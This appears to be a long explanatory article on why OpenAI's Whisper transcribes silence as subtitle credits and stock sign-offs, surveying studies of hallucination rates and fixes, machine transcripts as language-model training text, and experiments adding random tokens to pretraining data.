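Freethink compares the case to Google's AI advice to put glue on pizza, which 404 Media traced to a Reddit post. Google's system used pages from a web search to write its answers, so the advice could have come from one of those pages without any model having memorised it.

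## Whisper: subtitle text that a speech recogniser writes over silence

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes a sentence when nobody is speaking. In German it may write "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", a subtitle credit naming a public broadcaster and a year. As with "vegetative electron microscopy", outsiders can't search the training set, so they have to infer the cause from the model's output. The inference is stronger here because Whisper learned language only from transcripts and a controlled experiment has reproduced this kind of error.

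### How OpenAI built the training set

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with whatever transcripts accompanied it, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts, 117,000 hours covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English translations.

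Nobody could check that much audio by hand, but training on the full set instead of 54,000 hours lowered the average word error rate from 10.9% to 9.9% in English and from 36.4% to 29.2% across other languages.

Many transcripts on the web come from older speech recognisers. The team tried to remove these because translation research had found that training on a mix of human and machine output can seriously harm a model. Most of the filtering rules checked for features that older recognisers left out, such as commas and normal capitalisation.

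The team also dropped pairs in which the speech and the transcript were in different languages, but kept those with English transcripts as translation examples. They then trained a first model, ranked the data sources by size and by the model's error rate on them, and inspected the worst ones. They found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of step with the audio, and some machine-made captions that the rules had missed.

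Whisper's developers cut the training audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. Whisper's encoder turns a segment into vectors, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, based on those vectors and the text so far. The decoder is therefore a language model that also receives audio. It learned to produce a special no-speech marker for segments without speech, though the developers included only a sample of these segments in training.

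### Why subtitle credits passed the filters

Suppose a video ends with half a minute of music, and a volunteer has added the subtitle "Subtitles by Jane Reid" over it. The last training example from that video then pairs music with four words that nobody speaks. The line is correctly spelled and true, and only someone who listens to the audio can tell that it doesn't belong in a transcript.

| OpenAI's check | Likely effect on the credit |
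|---|---|
| Remove transcripts with the typing habits of a machine | Passes, because a person typed the subtitles |
| Remove pairs in different languages | Passes if the subtitles are in the language of the speech |
| Remove near-copies of transcripts | Passes, because the same credit ends many different transcripts |
| Inspect sources with high error rates | Passes, because four extra words in a ten-minute transcript of 1,500 words add only 0.3 points |

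Sign-offs such as "Thanks for watching" are harder to judge because many people say them aloud. They become bad training examples when a subtitler types them over music, or when the subtitles run a few seconds late and the words fall into the next segment, which is silent.

*The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes reports from Whisper users in several languages. Whisper transcribed complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", and Romanian transcripts ended with a request to like and subscribe. The Arabic credit is slightly puzzling because translated subtitles normally accompany speech in another language, so the language check should have removed them. Perhaps the software misidentified the spoken language, which seems most likely on recordings with a lot of music.

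### How often Whisper writes over silence

The measured rate depends heavily on the clips and settings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, cite a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which large-v3, a later version of Whisper, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. The text was often an acknowledgement, a subtitle-style phrase, a filler word or an imitation of an animal sound.

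*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found higher rates on 42 silent clips. The clips were recordings of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room, at six noise levels and seven lengths. The table gives the share of clips on which each of three versions of Whisper wrote at least one word. Turbo is a faster version of large-v3 with a much smaller decoder.

| Clips | Number | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
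|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds without voices | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

If a lone full stop counts as output, all three models produced output for every clip. There are only 42 silent clips, so each accounts for 2.4 percentage points, and large-v3 and turbo differ by just one clip in the first row. Some of the music may also contain singing.

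Whisper's software has a rule for rejecting segments that probably contain no speech. With that rule on, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala still got text from the large-v3 model for 44% of one set of environmental sounds and 76% of a set of city noises. The model transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you" and a rooster as "i'm the best".

Whisper also adds stock phrases to transcripts of long recordings of real speech. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast to which Whisper added YouTube-style endings, sometimes repeating one line for the last several minutes. The first large version and large-v3 both did this.

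### Invented sentences in the 2023 service

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of text that Whisper invents. It tested the service on 13,140 short interview clips in April and May 2023, before several updates. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, usually after an accurate transcription of the speaker's words.

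The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. Whisper added relatives, illnesses or website links to other transcripts. After the words "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", it wrote "Thank you for watching!"

The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Invented text was more likely in transcripts of clips with a larger share of silence, which fits the results on silent clips.

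To find candidates, the researchers transcribed each clip twice and looked for differences. They note that this misses any invention that came out the same both times. It may well have missed stock phrases more often than other inventions, because a phrase the model has memorised is more likely to recur word for word.

When the researchers retested Whisper on the 187 worst clips in December 2023, it still invented text for only 12 of them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text on the same clips. The comparison favours these rivals because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed.

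### Evidence about the cause

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI could see Whisper's training data, and they traced one similar error to it. Early versions of the model added speakers' names and nearly always got them wrong. Many training transcripts include the speaker's name, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals it, so the model learned to guess. Whisper can therefore learn to write text that the audio doesn't support if enough transcripts contain it. The researchers stopped the guessing with a short extra round of training on transcripts without names.

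*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why Whisper writes text over silence, which is that its training set may pair silence, noise or music with arbitrary text. OpenAI's public description of *whisper-large-v3* puts more weight on the decoder, and suggests that the model invents text because it combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

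The German credit is good evidence that its wording came from the training set, though it doesn't show what audio the wording accompanied there. Whisper had no earlier stage of training on ordinary text, so its decoder could hardly have learned the name of a broadcaster, one of its services and a year anywhere else. "Thank you" is much weaker evidence because people say it all the time.

#### A controlled experiment with mismatched transcripts

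Frieske and Shi tested whether training on mismatched audio and transcripts can cause this kind of error in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024). They adapted the translation experiment in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained five models on about 104,000 audiobook clips each, and gave four of them another 10,000 clips with the wrong transcripts.

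| Extra training pairs | Average word error rate | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | |
| Repeated audio, each time with a different transcript | 12.2% | Little change |
| Different audio, each with a different wrong transcript | 13.9% | More invented sentences when a clip begins with noise |
| The same few wrong pairs, repeated | 15.4% | More repetition of words |
| Different audio with repeated transcripts | 27.4% | Copies of the repeated transcripts |

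The last row is closest to the suspected problem in Whisper, where many different recordings end with the same credit. Most errors from the model in that row were copies of the repeated transcripts. Fluent text unrelated to the audio made up 8% of its output on the test clips, compared with 1% to 2% for the other models trained on mismatched pairs.

When Frieske and Shi put a second of noise in front of the test clips, the model in the third row invented more sentences, and it mostly did not copy them from its training transcripts. Bad pairs can therefore make a model more likely to invent text in general, even if no phrase repeats.

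The experiment shows that the suspected cause can produce the effect, but not that it did so in Whisper. In the experiment, the mismatched clips contained speech, not silence, and made up almost a tenth of the training set. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of Whisper's training segments have a credit or sign-off that doesn't match the audio.

#### What the decoder contributes

Clear speech rules out almost every sentence except the right one. During silence, the decoder depends mainly on which text is common in its training transcripts, because the audio rules out very little.

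The way Whisper begins a transcript may make this worse. This is an inference from the format that Radford and colleagues describe, and nobody has tested it on their data. Suppose that 1,000 training segments contain only music. For 950 of them the transcript is empty, so the decoder learns to start with the no-speech marker. The other 50 have a credit as their transcript, so the decoder learns to start with the language and transcription markers and then write the credit.

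A model that matched these frequencies would give the no-speech marker a probability of 95%. But transcription software typically skips to the other two markers and has the decoder continue from there. Only the 50 segments with credits continued past those markers, so the decoder writes a credit. A fairly small number of bad pairs could therefore have a large effect.

The software can still use the probability of the no-speech marker as a warning. Radford and colleagues found that this wasn't reliable enough alone, so their check requires both a no-speech probability above 0.6 and an average log probability below −1 for the text. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. The check has the same weakness as a perplexity filter, because a memorised credit can easily score above −1. It lowered the average word error rate on long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%, and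 the team called such measures a workaround.

### Recognisers trained on machine transcripts

A test on YouTube captions suggests that OpenAI was right to worry about transcripts made by other recognisers. For *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) collected 86,400 hours of audio with user-uploaded ("manual") captions and 335,845 hours with YouTube's automatic captions. They removed badly aligned clips from both sets, then trained one English model on 100,000 clips with manual captions and another on 100,000 with automatic ones.

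| Type of error | Trained on manual captions | Trained on automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing characters | 7.5% | 26.6% |
| Wrong characters | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Extra characters | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| All errors (character error rate) | 14.9% | 32.3% |

The model trained on automatic captions did far worse than the other model, almost entirely because it left out text. It also added less text than the other model did. This is nearly the opposite of Whisper's problem, which is writing text over silence.

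Clip length also affects the comparison, along with caption accuracy. YouTube splits automatic captions into short pieces that average 3.2 seconds of audio, against 5.6 seconds for manual captions. If those averages still held after filtering, 100,000 clips came to about 89 hours of audio with automatic captions and 156 hours with manual ones. A model trained on short pieces may also stop too early on longer clips. A fairer test would use the same recordings, cut at the same points, with each kind of caption.

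#### Using one recogniser to check another's training data

*OLMoASR* describes filters for a similar collection of web audio, each tested by training a small model on what remained. When the data had passed only a language check, the model's average word error rate was 37.2%. Removing transcripts with repeated lines lowered it to 22.7%, although this discarded 40% of the audio. Removing transcripts that were mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case lowered it only to 32.4%.

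The most effective single filter compared each uploaded transcript with a machine-made one and dropped the audio and its uploaded transcript if the two transcripts differed too much. It removed 55% of the audio and lowered the error rate to 20.7%.

Unlike OpenAI's typing rules, this filter uses the audio. It also works on short segments, so it can remove a credit over music without discarding the rest of the video. This works only if the checking recogniser outputs no text for the music. If it outputs "Thanks for watching", that would match the same sign-off in the uploaded transcript, and the filter would keep it.

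#### Models that learn from Whisper

OpenAI later trained large-v3 mostly on machine transcripts, using 4 million hours of audio transcribed by large-v2 and 1 million hours with transcripts from the web. OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. In Zolkepli's tests, it also wrote words over silence less often, so learning from an older model's transcripts didn't make the problem worse overall. The two versions differ in other ways, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it filtered the 4 million hours.

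Other models trained on Whisper's transcripts include Distil-Whisper, the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper, and Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. Their developers try to remove bad transcripts before training. Zolkepli argues that this removes examples of the error without teaching the new model to avoid it. If a filter drops every clip on which Whisper wrote a sentence over music, the new model never learns that the right transcript for music is blank.

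This is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these models. The argument also better explains why models produce text over silence than why they inherit particular phrases. Perfectly filtered transcripts would contain no false subtitle credits, so a model trained from scratch on them would not learn to write them. Canary's developers also added audio without speech to its training set to reduce invented text, so Canary isn't a clear example of the problem.

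Speech collections can hide Whisper's failures even without such filters, because their makers usually keep only the audio where someone is talking. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted the clips where the model got stuck repeating itself or wrote words where a voice detector found no speech. This happened on 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech, and 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube clips.

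The cutting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. AudioSet is a collection of sound events, so many of its clips would have little speech in any case. But a developer who tested only on GigaSpeech would reasonably conclude that the problem was rare.

### Teaching a model when to stay silent

One fix is to train Whisper further on silence, noise and music paired with blank transcripts. Mesolitica, a Malaysian group, included such audio in the training data for its Malay versions of Whisper. One of these models produced text for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it also produced nothing for 58% of clips that really did contain a repeated word or phrase.

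A model trained further only on silence can succeed by learning to recognise that nobody is speaking, or by becoming less likely to write anything at all. If "Thank you for watching" is always wrong in the new training data, the model can also learn never to write it, even when someone says it.

Zolkepli therefore added recordings of the same phrases. He started with a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages that Whisper and similar models were known to hallucinate. Most had appeared only once and looked like random fragments, so he kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice. He then used speech synthesis software to generate recordings of them, and 22,845 training clips and 6,267 test clips passed a quality check.

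Zolkepli trained large-v3 further with 33 settings, once with the spoken phrases and once without. All versions also received blank examples and a smaller amount of real speech. The table shows the version he considers best, the matching version without the spoken phrases, and two models for comparison. "Voiceless clips" are 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector found no speech.

| Model | Wrote words on voiceless clips | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Average character error rate, 58 languages |
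|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Mesolitica's model | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 168.1% |
| Trained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Trained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

(A character error rate can exceed 100% if a model adds a lot of text.)

The best version wrote words on 1 of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), compared with 61.9% for the original. Across all settings, adding the spoken phrases reduced writing over voiceless clips in 31 of 33 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. Writing over voiceless clips fell by a median of 11.8 points, and recovery of spoken phrases rose by a median of 18.6 points.

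The version in the table is one of the two exceptions. The matching version without spoken phrases wrote text much less often on voiceless clips, but it missed almost half of the spoken phrases. Both versions have an English word error rate just above 4.0%, the limit Zolkepli set for usable models. In all 30 pairs within that limit, adding the phrases made the model write text less often on voiceless clips, but the reduction was usually much smaller than the drop from 99.9% to 47.8%.

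Zolkepli had collected most of the clips because large-v3 wrote words over them, so the starting figure of 99.9% doesn't estimate how often Whisper fails on ordinary recordings. The comparison between the paired versions is more reliable, since both transcribed the same clips.

It is less clear why the spoken phrases helped. Adding them lowered the share of blank examples from 77% to 47% and supplied far more speech in far more languages, so other synthetic sentences might have helped about as much. Comparing the stock phrases with an equal number of ordinary sentences, read by the same software, would test this. The test of phrase recovery also used synthetic voices, so it may favour models trained on them.

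Every version did worse than the original across the 58 languages, though English accuracy barely changed in most versions. The spoken phrases reduced this damage but did not prevent it. Training loss would also have been a poor guide to the damage. It was lower without the spoken phrases (a median of 0.32 against 0.62 for most of the settings) because blank transcripts are easy to predict.

### Repairs that leave most of the model alone

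Some repairs change much less of the model. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) summarises a method called Calm-Whisper, whose developers found that 3 of the 20 attention heads in large-v3's decoder, the components that select which earlier information to use, accounted for more than 75% of the invented text. Further training aimed at these heads cut the rate of invented text on audio without speech from 99.97% to 15.51%, and the word error rate on real speech hardly changed. But a standard test of read speech may contain few sign-offs, so it might not show whether the model had stopped transcribing them.

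Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did no training. They recorded the decoder's internal activity on clips where Whisper had invented text and on clips it had correctly left blank. From the differences, they calculated a few directions in the decoder's vectors that were associated with invented text. While Whisper transcribes a new clip, their software removes the part of each vector along those directions, but only if Whisper's no-speech probability is at least 5%.

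They compared this with two simpler methods. One deletes known stock phrases from the finished transcript, and the other, WhisperX, uses a separate voice detector to remove silence before Whisper receives the audio. The table gives results for large-v3.

| Method | Text on clips without speech, average | Word error rate, clear English | Real speech wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own rule | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
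| Phrase list | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Changing the decoder's vectors | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |

The voice detector looks like the better choice for most users because it did almost as well on clips without speech and lost none of the real speech. The phrase list removed very little, perhaps because the researchers built it from one small set of sounds. Zolkepli found that 53.6% of large-v3's inventions on voiceless clips exactly matched an entry in his much longer list, so a longer list would probably remove more. But it would also delete a listed phrase when someone really says it, unless the software first checks that the audio is silent.

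These tests used clips with no speech. In the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues studied, the invented sentences mostly followed real speech in the same clip. A voice detector might remove a long pause from such a clip, but it has to keep the speech, and Whisper can still add an invented sentence after it.

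## Automatic transcripts as training text for language models

Developers also train language models on transcripts from Whisper and similar systems, without the audio. Lectures, interviews and tutorials contain a lot that nobody has written down, and most text collections contain little conversation. But the papers on the main text collections don't measure how much transcription errors harm the models.

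### Human captions and machine transcripts

The Pile, an 825 GiB, mostly English text collection from the research group EleutherAI, includes YouTube subtitles. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe them as human-made captions. According to Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, video owners or volunteers added the captions and EleutherAI scraped them. Uploaders can also post machine-made transcripts, so some of these captions may be machine-made.

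In April 2024, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the text. OpenAI has not published a description of GPT-4's training data.

The Common Pile, which is separate from the similarly named Common Corpus, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. For its video transcripts, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) picked over 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and ran Whisper on their videos. They chose channels that publish original material because people often re-upload other people's videos under an open licence they have no right to grant. For the same reason, they rejected YouTube Commons, the set of transcripts in Common Corpus.

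| Collection | Videos | Source of the transcripts | Amount of text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 173,651 documents | Video owners or volunteers | 3.73 GiB | Not restricted to open licences |
| GPT-4, as reported | Over 1 million hours | Whisper | Unknown | Unknown |
| Common Corpus | 2,063,066 | Not stated | Not given separately | CC BY |
| Common Pile | 1,129,692 | Whisper | 21.5 GB, or 18.6 GB after filtering | CC BY |

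(CC BY lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its creator.)

Langlais and colleagues write that they "collected" audio transcripts for Common Corpus but don't say how. They may have downloaded YouTube's own captions, some of which are automatic. They also say the corpus's multilingual text was never machine-translated, which would be hard to guarantee for automatic captions because YouTube's system sometimes translates foreign speech.

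Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models because its legal status is unsettled. Whisper's transcripts are a borderline case of such text, since they can contain sentences that nobody in the video said.

The Common Pile's transcripts come from about 470,000 hours of video, with an average of about 46,000 characters per hour, or roughly 140 words a minute. That is an ordinary speaking pace, so long repeated passages and large gaps are probably uncommon, unless they cancel out. The average can't be used to estimate how common smaller errors are.

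An hour of video comes to about 11,000 tokens, so OpenAI's million hours would give about 11 billion. Langlais and colleagues report that recent documented models trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so the transcripts would make up less than 0.1% of such a training set.

### Errors that remain in the text

The same transcription error can matter more to a speech recogniser than to a language model. A language model trains on the text alone, so an invented sign-off such as "Thanks for watching" does not conflict with any audio. Many videos do end that way, so a few extra copies probably do little harm. An invented sentence in the middle of an interview is worse because it can attribute a false statement to a real person.

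Missing punctuation is mainly a problem with YouTube's automatic captions. Whisper usually includes punctuation and capitals, so its transcripts look more like ordinary prose and filters are more likely to miss its mistakes.

Misheard names are very hard to find from the text alone. If a speech recogniser writes "Reed" for "Reid" throughout a lecture, every sentence still reads well, and a language model could associate the lecture's facts with the wrong name.

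Repeated passages are easier to find. The average video in the Common Pile lasts about 25 minutes. If Whisper repeats one line for the last three minutes, the repetition could fill about 12% of the transcript, and Gopher's 10% limit on repeated ten-word sequences would catch it. But that rule would remove the whole transcript, including the good text from the first 22 minutes.

Failed translations into English normally pass a language identifier, as machine-translated patents do.

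### How MERLOT's developers cleaned captions

In 2021, Zellers and colleagues tried to fix YouTube's automatic captions by rewriting them as written English. They started with Grover, a language model pretrained only on news articles, and made training examples by damaging clean articles:

1. They cut each article to 600 tokens, put it in lower case and removed the punctuation.
2. They replaced 1% of the words. A quarter of the replacements were words with the same pronunciation, and the rest were random tokens.
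3. They put a filler such as "umm" before 1% of the words.

The model learned to produce the damaged article followed by the clean one. Training gave errors on the damaged part a hundredth of the normal weight, so the model mostly learned to write the clean version. But it also learned what damaged captions look like, so it could estimate the probability of the text in a real caption track.

The perplexity filter relied on that estimate and dropped a whole video if any 512-token stretch scored above 200. At a perplexity of 200, the model gives a typical token a probability of about 0.5%. The longest videos the researchers accepted ran for 20 minutes, or about seven or eight stretches, so one bad stretch could remove a lot of usable text. The researchers used the filter to remove very poor captions, such as failed translations, but at least one got through.

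The artificial damage differed from real captions in its mix of errors. A 600-token article, or roughly 450 words, would contain only about one sound-alike mistake, while every sentence had lost its capitals and punctuation. The model therefore got far more training in restoring punctuation than in correcting misheard words.

The model correcting the captions also had no access to the audio. Given "the doctor gave read a prescription", it might write "The doctor gave Reed a prescription." That sentence reads better than the caption, but the name is still wrong and the error is harder to notice. The researchers also had the model choose each token at random from the most likely options, so two runs could correct the same caption differently.

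Rewriting the captions helped MERLOT. After five passes through the training videos, the model correctly answered 75.2% of a set of common-sense questions about images. With raw captions, it scored 2.4 points lower. Training on about a sixth as many videos for the same number of steps lowered the score by the same amount.

This result is hard to apply to text-only models. MERLOT learned from video frames as well as captions, and its text component started from RoBERTa, a model already trained on written text. The test questions were also in written English. Much of the gain could therefore have come from punctuation and capitals, which the experiment did not test separately from corrected words.

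### Cleaning in newer collections

Kandpal and colleagues transcribed the audio of YouTube videos themselves instead of using YouTube's captions. A better speech recogniser can recover words that rewriting a faulty transcript cannot, because it works from the recording. But after transcription they relied on general text filters, which checked each transcript's language, length and toxicity and masked personal details such as phone numbers. Filtering left 998,104 of the 1,129,692 transcripts.

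None of those filters was designed to find transcription errors. For old books and patents, the researchers also removed documents whose words were too improbable under a model based on word frequency. They did not use that check on the transcripts, and it would probably have caught few errors. A word-frequency model ignores word order, so it would rate "the doctor gave read a prescription" as more probable than "the doctor gave Reid a prescription", because "read" is a more common word than "Reid". The researchers applied Gopher's repetition rules to the Common Pile's web pages, but don't list them among the filters for the transcripts.

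The cleaning tools that Langlais and colleagues describe for Common Corpus mainly target OCR errors, toxic language and personal information. MERLOT's developers were in some ways more careful with transcripts in 2021, although they started with worse ones.

A developer who has the audio could run two different recognisers and keep only the passages on which they agree. This would miss any mistake that both recognisers make, which is most likely with rare names. *OLMoASR* used a similar comparison to filter training data for speech recognition.

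### What the training comparisons measure

Gao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 40 GB from each of three sources: the Pile, English text from Common Crawl, and CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered by perplexity. They measured how well each model predicted new text of various kinds. The table gives some results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on Common Crawl | Trained on CC-100 |
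|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subtitles | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.33 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1.12 | 1.49 | 2.71 |
| English film and television subtitles | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.18 |

The Pile model did much better than the CC-100 model on YouTube subtitles, but this is weak evidence that transcripts are useful training text. The YouTube subtitles and the parliamentary proceedings are in many languages, while the other two training sets were English only. On the English film and television subtitles, the gap was less than 0.1. Most of the advantage on YouTube subtitles therefore probably came from training on other languages rather than on speech. The three training sets also differ in almost every other way.

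The Common Pile project came closer to measuring the value of each source. Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on single sources for 28 billion tokens each, and used the results to decide how often to repeat each source in the final training mixture. They published the mixture but not the single-source models' scores.

The YouTube transcripts may not have had a run of their own. According to the main text, the researchers tested only sources large enough to fill 28 billion tokens in fewer than four passes. The filtered transcripts hold 4.7 billion tokens, so they would have needed six. (An appendix says that they tested every source.)

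The researchers generally assumed that the smaller sources were high quality and used them six times in a trillion tokens of training. They used the YouTube transcripts only once, which made them 0.47% of the mixture. They used research papers from arXiv, a source of almost the same size, six times, and did the same with the official record of the British Parliament, which is also a record of speech. They also left the YouTube transcripts out of the final stage of training, which used only sources they considered high quality. They don't explain either decision, so the low weight may reflect a poor test result or just a judgment about transcripts.

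In another experiment, they removed a set of question-answering and similar tasks that made up 0.51% of the mixture and trained the small model again. Its average over seven tests fell from 40.8 to 40.0, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday continuations, fell from 39.9 to 37.6. Removing the transcripts in the same way would have shown whether they help, though the effect might well be smaller because transcripts resemble test questions much less.

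The model trained on the Common Pile mixture did badly on HellaSwag compared with models trained on ordinary web text. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the mixture has too little text like personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. The YouTube channels in the mixture include tutorials, reviews and vlogs, so more passes over their transcripts might have partly made up for this shortage.

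### Separating transcription errors from spoken style

None of these experiments separates the effect of transcription errors from the effect of spoken style. Even a perfect transcript contains false starts, fillers and sentences that depend on something visible on the screen, so a model trained on transcripts could do worse than one trained on articles even if the recogniser made no errors. *YODAS* compares manual and automatic captions, but it doesn't separate the two effects either, because it trained speech recognisers and used different clips for each kind of caption.

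A proper test would use one set of recordings and train the same text model on four versions of what people said:

| Version | Words | Punctuation and capitals | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate transcript | Correct | Yes | Spoken |
| Machine transcript | With recognition errors | Yes | Spoken |
| Unpunctuated machine transcript | With recognition errors | No | Spoken |
| Edited transcript | Correct | Yes | Written |

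Comparing models trained on the accurate and machine transcripts would show how much recognition errors harm performance. Removing the punctuation from the machine transcripts would show how much of MERLOT's gain could have come from punctuation alone. Comparing the accurate and edited transcripts would show the effect of spoken style.

All four versions should cover the same recordings, even if they differ slightly in length, because a recogniser that skips words also removes content. The transcripts would need to make up much more than 0.5% of the training text, or the differences could be too small to measure. Each model would also need several training runs, since scores vary somewhat by chance.

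Accurate transcripts would be the main expense. The audio with user-uploaded captions in *YODAS* would give about a billion tokens at the Common Pile's rate of tokens per hour of audio, which is enough to train a small model or continue training a larger one. People would still have to check a good part of the captions against the audio, because uploaded captions can contain credits, paraphrases and machine-generated text.

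Average benchmark scores would miss some of the likely harm, so the researchers could also ask each model about people whose names the recogniser got wrong. They could also count how often each model writes a sign-off or repeats the same line over and over when continuing an ordinary passage.

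## Random tokens added to training data: effects on loss, tasks and stability

Real machine errors come mixed with spoken style, old spelling or unusual subjects, so the effect of the errors alone is hard to measure. Some researchers take fairly clean text and add random tokens, which lets them set the exact noise ratio (the share of training tokens that are corrupted or meaningless). In small models, random tokens do little harm if they come in separate documents. They do more harm if they replace the words the model is learning to predict, and inserting them between real words can make training fail.

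### Junk data and stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. Because they generated these facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce them. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

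In the next experiment, the training data contained seven junk tokens for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of 100 million. More exposures helped, but even with 1,000, capacity was lower by a factor of 1.3 than in models trained with 100 exposures and no junk.

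The useful facts appeared 100 times with or without the junk, so the drop in capacity can't be due to the model seeing them less often. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special token at the start of every useful passage cut the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and they suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from the model struggling to tell useful text from junk. Random tokens look nothing like real text, so they might do much less harm.

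### A small rise in loss

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested this with models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The clean text was OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens. To imitate gibberish from badly decoded web pages, they drew tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, after making roughly 100 of the tokens more frequent than the rest. They describe the training data as a mixture:

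P(mixed) = α × P(noise) + (1 − α) × P(clean)

The noise ratio α was 1%, 5% or 20%. The noise was added to the end of the training set, so almost no passages contained both noise and real text.

On clean test text, the loss was 0.2% higher with 5% noise and about 1% higher with 20% noise. For a loss of around 3, those increases are about 0.006 and 0.03. The loss kept falling with longer training, even at 20% noise.

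Ru and colleagues call the effect disproportionately small, but there is no reason to expect 5% noise to raise the loss by 5%. It is more useful to ask how much extra training would make up the difference. They also trained a 774-million-parameter model, whose loss with 5% noise was 0.03 higher after 50,000 updates and 0.01 higher after 100,000. Without noise, doubling the training from 50,000 to 100,000 updates had lowered the loss by only 0.07. At that rate, making up a rise of 0.01 to 0.03 would take roughly 10% to 35% more training. (The losses are rounded to two decimals, so this is a rough estimate.)

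Each model in the main experiment also trained on about 197 billion tokens, enough for about 25 passes through OpenWebText. With 20% noise, a model still made about 20 passes through the clean text, and the last few passes probably added little.

### Why random text is easy to keep apart

Ru and colleagues' explanation depends on the assumption that no sequence of tokens can begin both a real passage and a noisy one. The model can then distinguish an opening such as "The doctor gave Reid" from a few random tokens, and learn separate predictions for real text and noise. The best possible predictions for real text are therefore the same with or without noise in the training set, so any harm must come from the model's limited capacity or from imperfect training.

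They also work out when a model would gain by giving up some accuracy on clean text to fit the noise. Let p(clean) be the typical probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the next clean token, calculated as e to the power of minus the loss, and let p(noise) be the same for noise. Suppose that fitting the noise costs k units of p(clean) for each unit of p(noise) gained. The trade can lower the overall loss only if

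α × p(clean) > (1 − α) × k × p(noise)

A model can assign more probability to random tokens by assigning less to clean ones, and k is the clean-token probability it loses per unit of random-token probability it gains. Random tokens are nearly impossible to predict, so k should be large. A clean loss of 2.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.055 for the correct token, while guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens gives each a probability of about 0.00002. At these values, the exchange stops lowering total loss once k reaches about 146 with 5% noise, or about 690 with 20% noise.

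Ru and colleagues report that k was significantly greater than 1 in their runs, but this doesn't show that it was that high. The proof also concerns the best possible model, not the one that training finds. The argument makes a small effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

One testable prediction of this explanation is that noise that is easier to learn should raise the loss on clean text less. The researchers tested this with Gaussian noise, drawing tokens from a bell curve instead of from the whole vocabulary, so that about 2,000 tokens made up 95% of the noise. With 5% of this noise in the training data, the model's loss on clean text was lower than with 5% of the ordinary noise.

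### Task scores with and without noise

Ru and colleagues then froze each model and trained two classifiers on its output, a linear one and a small neural network, for each of four tasks. Three tasks were to classify the sentiment of reviews, and the fourth was to classify newsgroup posts by topic. The table gives the average accuracy.

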